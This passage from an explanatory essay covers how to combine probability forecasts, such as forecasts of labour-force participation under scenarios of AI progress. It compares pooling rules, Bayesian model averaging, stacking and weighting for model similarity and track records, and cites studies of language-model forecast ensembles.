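A forecaster can give larger weights to the models she trusts more, and change the weights as evidence arrives. Statisticians used to compare pooling rules mainly by their formal properties, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys and classifies that work. One such property is that updating the forecasts on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating.

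Suppose new data appear that are three times as likely if participation falls below 60% as if it doesn't. With the geometric mean of odds, the three models' combined probability of that fall is 25.6% whether the update comes before or after pooling. With the linear pool, it is 32.5% if the update comes first and 38.6% if pooling does.

The two answers agree if the forecaster also updates the weights. The third model gave the new data the highest probability, so its weight should rise from a third to 44.6%, while the weights of the first and second fall to 25.7% and 29.7%. The linear pool of the updated models is then 38.6% in either order. This method is called Bayesian model averaging, and the general formula is

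new weight = old weight × probability the model gave to the data, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. If none is, the weights can become very lopsided for no good reason. Suppose one crude model gives every occupation a 90% chance of growing and another gives every occupation a 10% chance. If 52 of 100 occupations grow, the data are 6,561 (9⁴) times as likely under the first model, so it gets 99.98% of the weight. The pooled forecast for the next occupation is then 90%, although the sensible forecast is about 52%.

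Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on outcomes not used to fit the models. In the example, stacking gives the first model a weight of 52.5%, and the combined forecast is 52%. It doesn't assume either model is true, but it needs enough outcomes to estimate the weights.

Recent tests on language models show how much fitted weights can help when there are enough outcomes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each of which had answered the same set of more than a thousand questions. Within each group they combined every pair of models that was less accurate than the group's best, choosing the weights on half of the questions and testing them on the other half.

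| Rule for combining two weaker models | Pairs at least as accurate as the group's best model | Pairs at least as accurate as both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

When the forecasts had equal weights, it made little difference whether probabilities or odds were averaged. Fitting the weights made a large difference, partly because Peng and colleagues didn't require the weights to add up to 1, so fitting could also correct forecasts that were too high or too low overall. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared classical rules with combinations learned from data for fifteen language models, and the learned combinations were again more accurate.

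Adding models didn't help consistently. At least one pair of models matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups. The count was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five.

Nobody can fit weights this way for participation in 2030 because no outcomes exist yet, and weights fitted to unemployment records from the 2010s are no substitute. Equal weights need neither a true model nor past outcomes, so they are the sensible starting point for forecasts like these.

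### Models that share assumptions

Equal weights are fair only if the models are separate sources of evidence. Suppose two research groups publish new versions of the first model, with the same exposure scores and the same assumption about demand, and both get 2%. The forecaster now has forecasts of 2%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

| Rule | Three models | After adding two copies of the first |
|---|---|---|
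| Linear pool | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Average of quantiles | 11.6% | 6.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Median | 10% | 2% |

Every result falls, although the copies contain no new evidence. The median is supposed to be the robust choice, but it falls the most in proportion because the copies now make up a majority.

Climate scientists have combined rival models for years. Research centres run dozens of climate models on the same emissions scenarios, and the spread of the results is a common measure of uncertainty. But some centres borrow one another's code for the atmosphere or the ocean, so their models make similar errors. Weighting every model equally, which climate scientists call "model democracy", therefore gives extra weight to the most widely borrowed code.

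One remedy is to give each model a weight proportional to

1 ÷ (1 + sum of its similarities to the other models)

where similarity runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for copies. Climate scientists usually multiply this by a score for how well the model reproduces the climate of the past. In the example, the three identical models would each get a third of a vote, and the linear pool would return to 17.3%. If their similarity were 0.5 instead of 1, they would each get half a vote and the pool would be 15.1%.

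Similarity between models is hard to measure. Two models may give the same answer because they share a mistake or because they are both right, and a rule that penalises agreement in the results would penalise both cases. For job forecasts, it is better to compare inputs, which researchers publish. Models that use the same 2023 exposure scores, the same experiments and the same assumption about demand should share one vote, while a model that reaches the same result from payroll records should get its own.

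### What a track record is worth

Forecasters who were accurate in the past probably deserve more weight, but a short record is weak evidence of skill. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.14 between a person's accuracy in one tournament season and the accuracy of her individual forecasts in a later season. Past accuracy therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the accuracy of those later forecasts. Much of that variation is luck on individual questions, so a record over hundreds of questions is more informative than one might infer from this figure.

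The most relevant recent track record is for forecasts of AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

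The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all covered the same 18 months and most were wrong for the same reason: AI improved faster than people expected. If the errors on twenty questions have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty contain about as much information as two independent questions. Suppose the faster forecasters gave each outcome three times the probability that the slower ones did. Treating the twenty questions as independent would make the faster group more than three billion times as credible (3²⁰). Treating them as two would make it nine times as credible, which is still enough to shift equal weights to 90% and 10%.

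The shift should apply to the probabilities of the AI scenarios, because those are what the record tests. Company leaders who predicted AI's abilities well have not yet shown that they can predict unemployment, and they have a commercial interest in making their products sound powerful. The revenue forecasts also justify a somewhat higher estimate of adoption, because they reflect how much customers will pay for AI, but they don't show whether adopting firms will employ fewer people.

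The record therefore supports changes like the earlier shift of the scenario probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%, which raises the economists' weighted forecast of growth in 2030 from about 2.5% to 2.9%. It provides almost no evidence on whether the more optimistic economists are right about growth if progress is rapid. Replacing the economists' median for that scenario, 3.3%, with their 75th percentile, 4.5%, would raise the weighted forecast further, to 3.5%.

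### When to leave the scenarios unpooled

Sometimes no single number or range is useful. The economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 is 59.2% if AI progress is slow, and the median of the computer scientists in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is 50% if it is rapid. Suppose someone thinks these two futures are equally likely and gives each forecast a standard deviation of 1 point. The linear pool and the average of quantiles are both centred on 54.6%. The average of quantiles gives a 68% chance that participation will be within 1 point of that figure. The linear pool gives about 0.02%, because it keeps two separate peaks with almost no probability between them.

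The linear pool gets the probabilities right here, but its centre misleads readers who take it for the most likely outcome. A forecaster should report the two scenarios separately, with the probability of each. Real forecasts have much wider, overlapping ranges, so this case is less common than the example suggests. It becomes more likely at longer horizons and when the scenarios differ in whether AI does whole jobs or only parts of them.

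Separate reporting is also better when readers will learn which scenario is happening before they have to act. A government that can wait until 2028 to expand unemployment insurance needs to know what participation would be under each scenario and which events would show that AI progress is rapid. A government that has to set its budget now also needs the pooled distribution.

Forecasters who can't justify probabilities for the scenarios should publish the result for each scenario and let readers supply their own probabilities, because a pooled figure would hide a guess in its weights. If they do have probabilities, they should publish them next to the scenario results.
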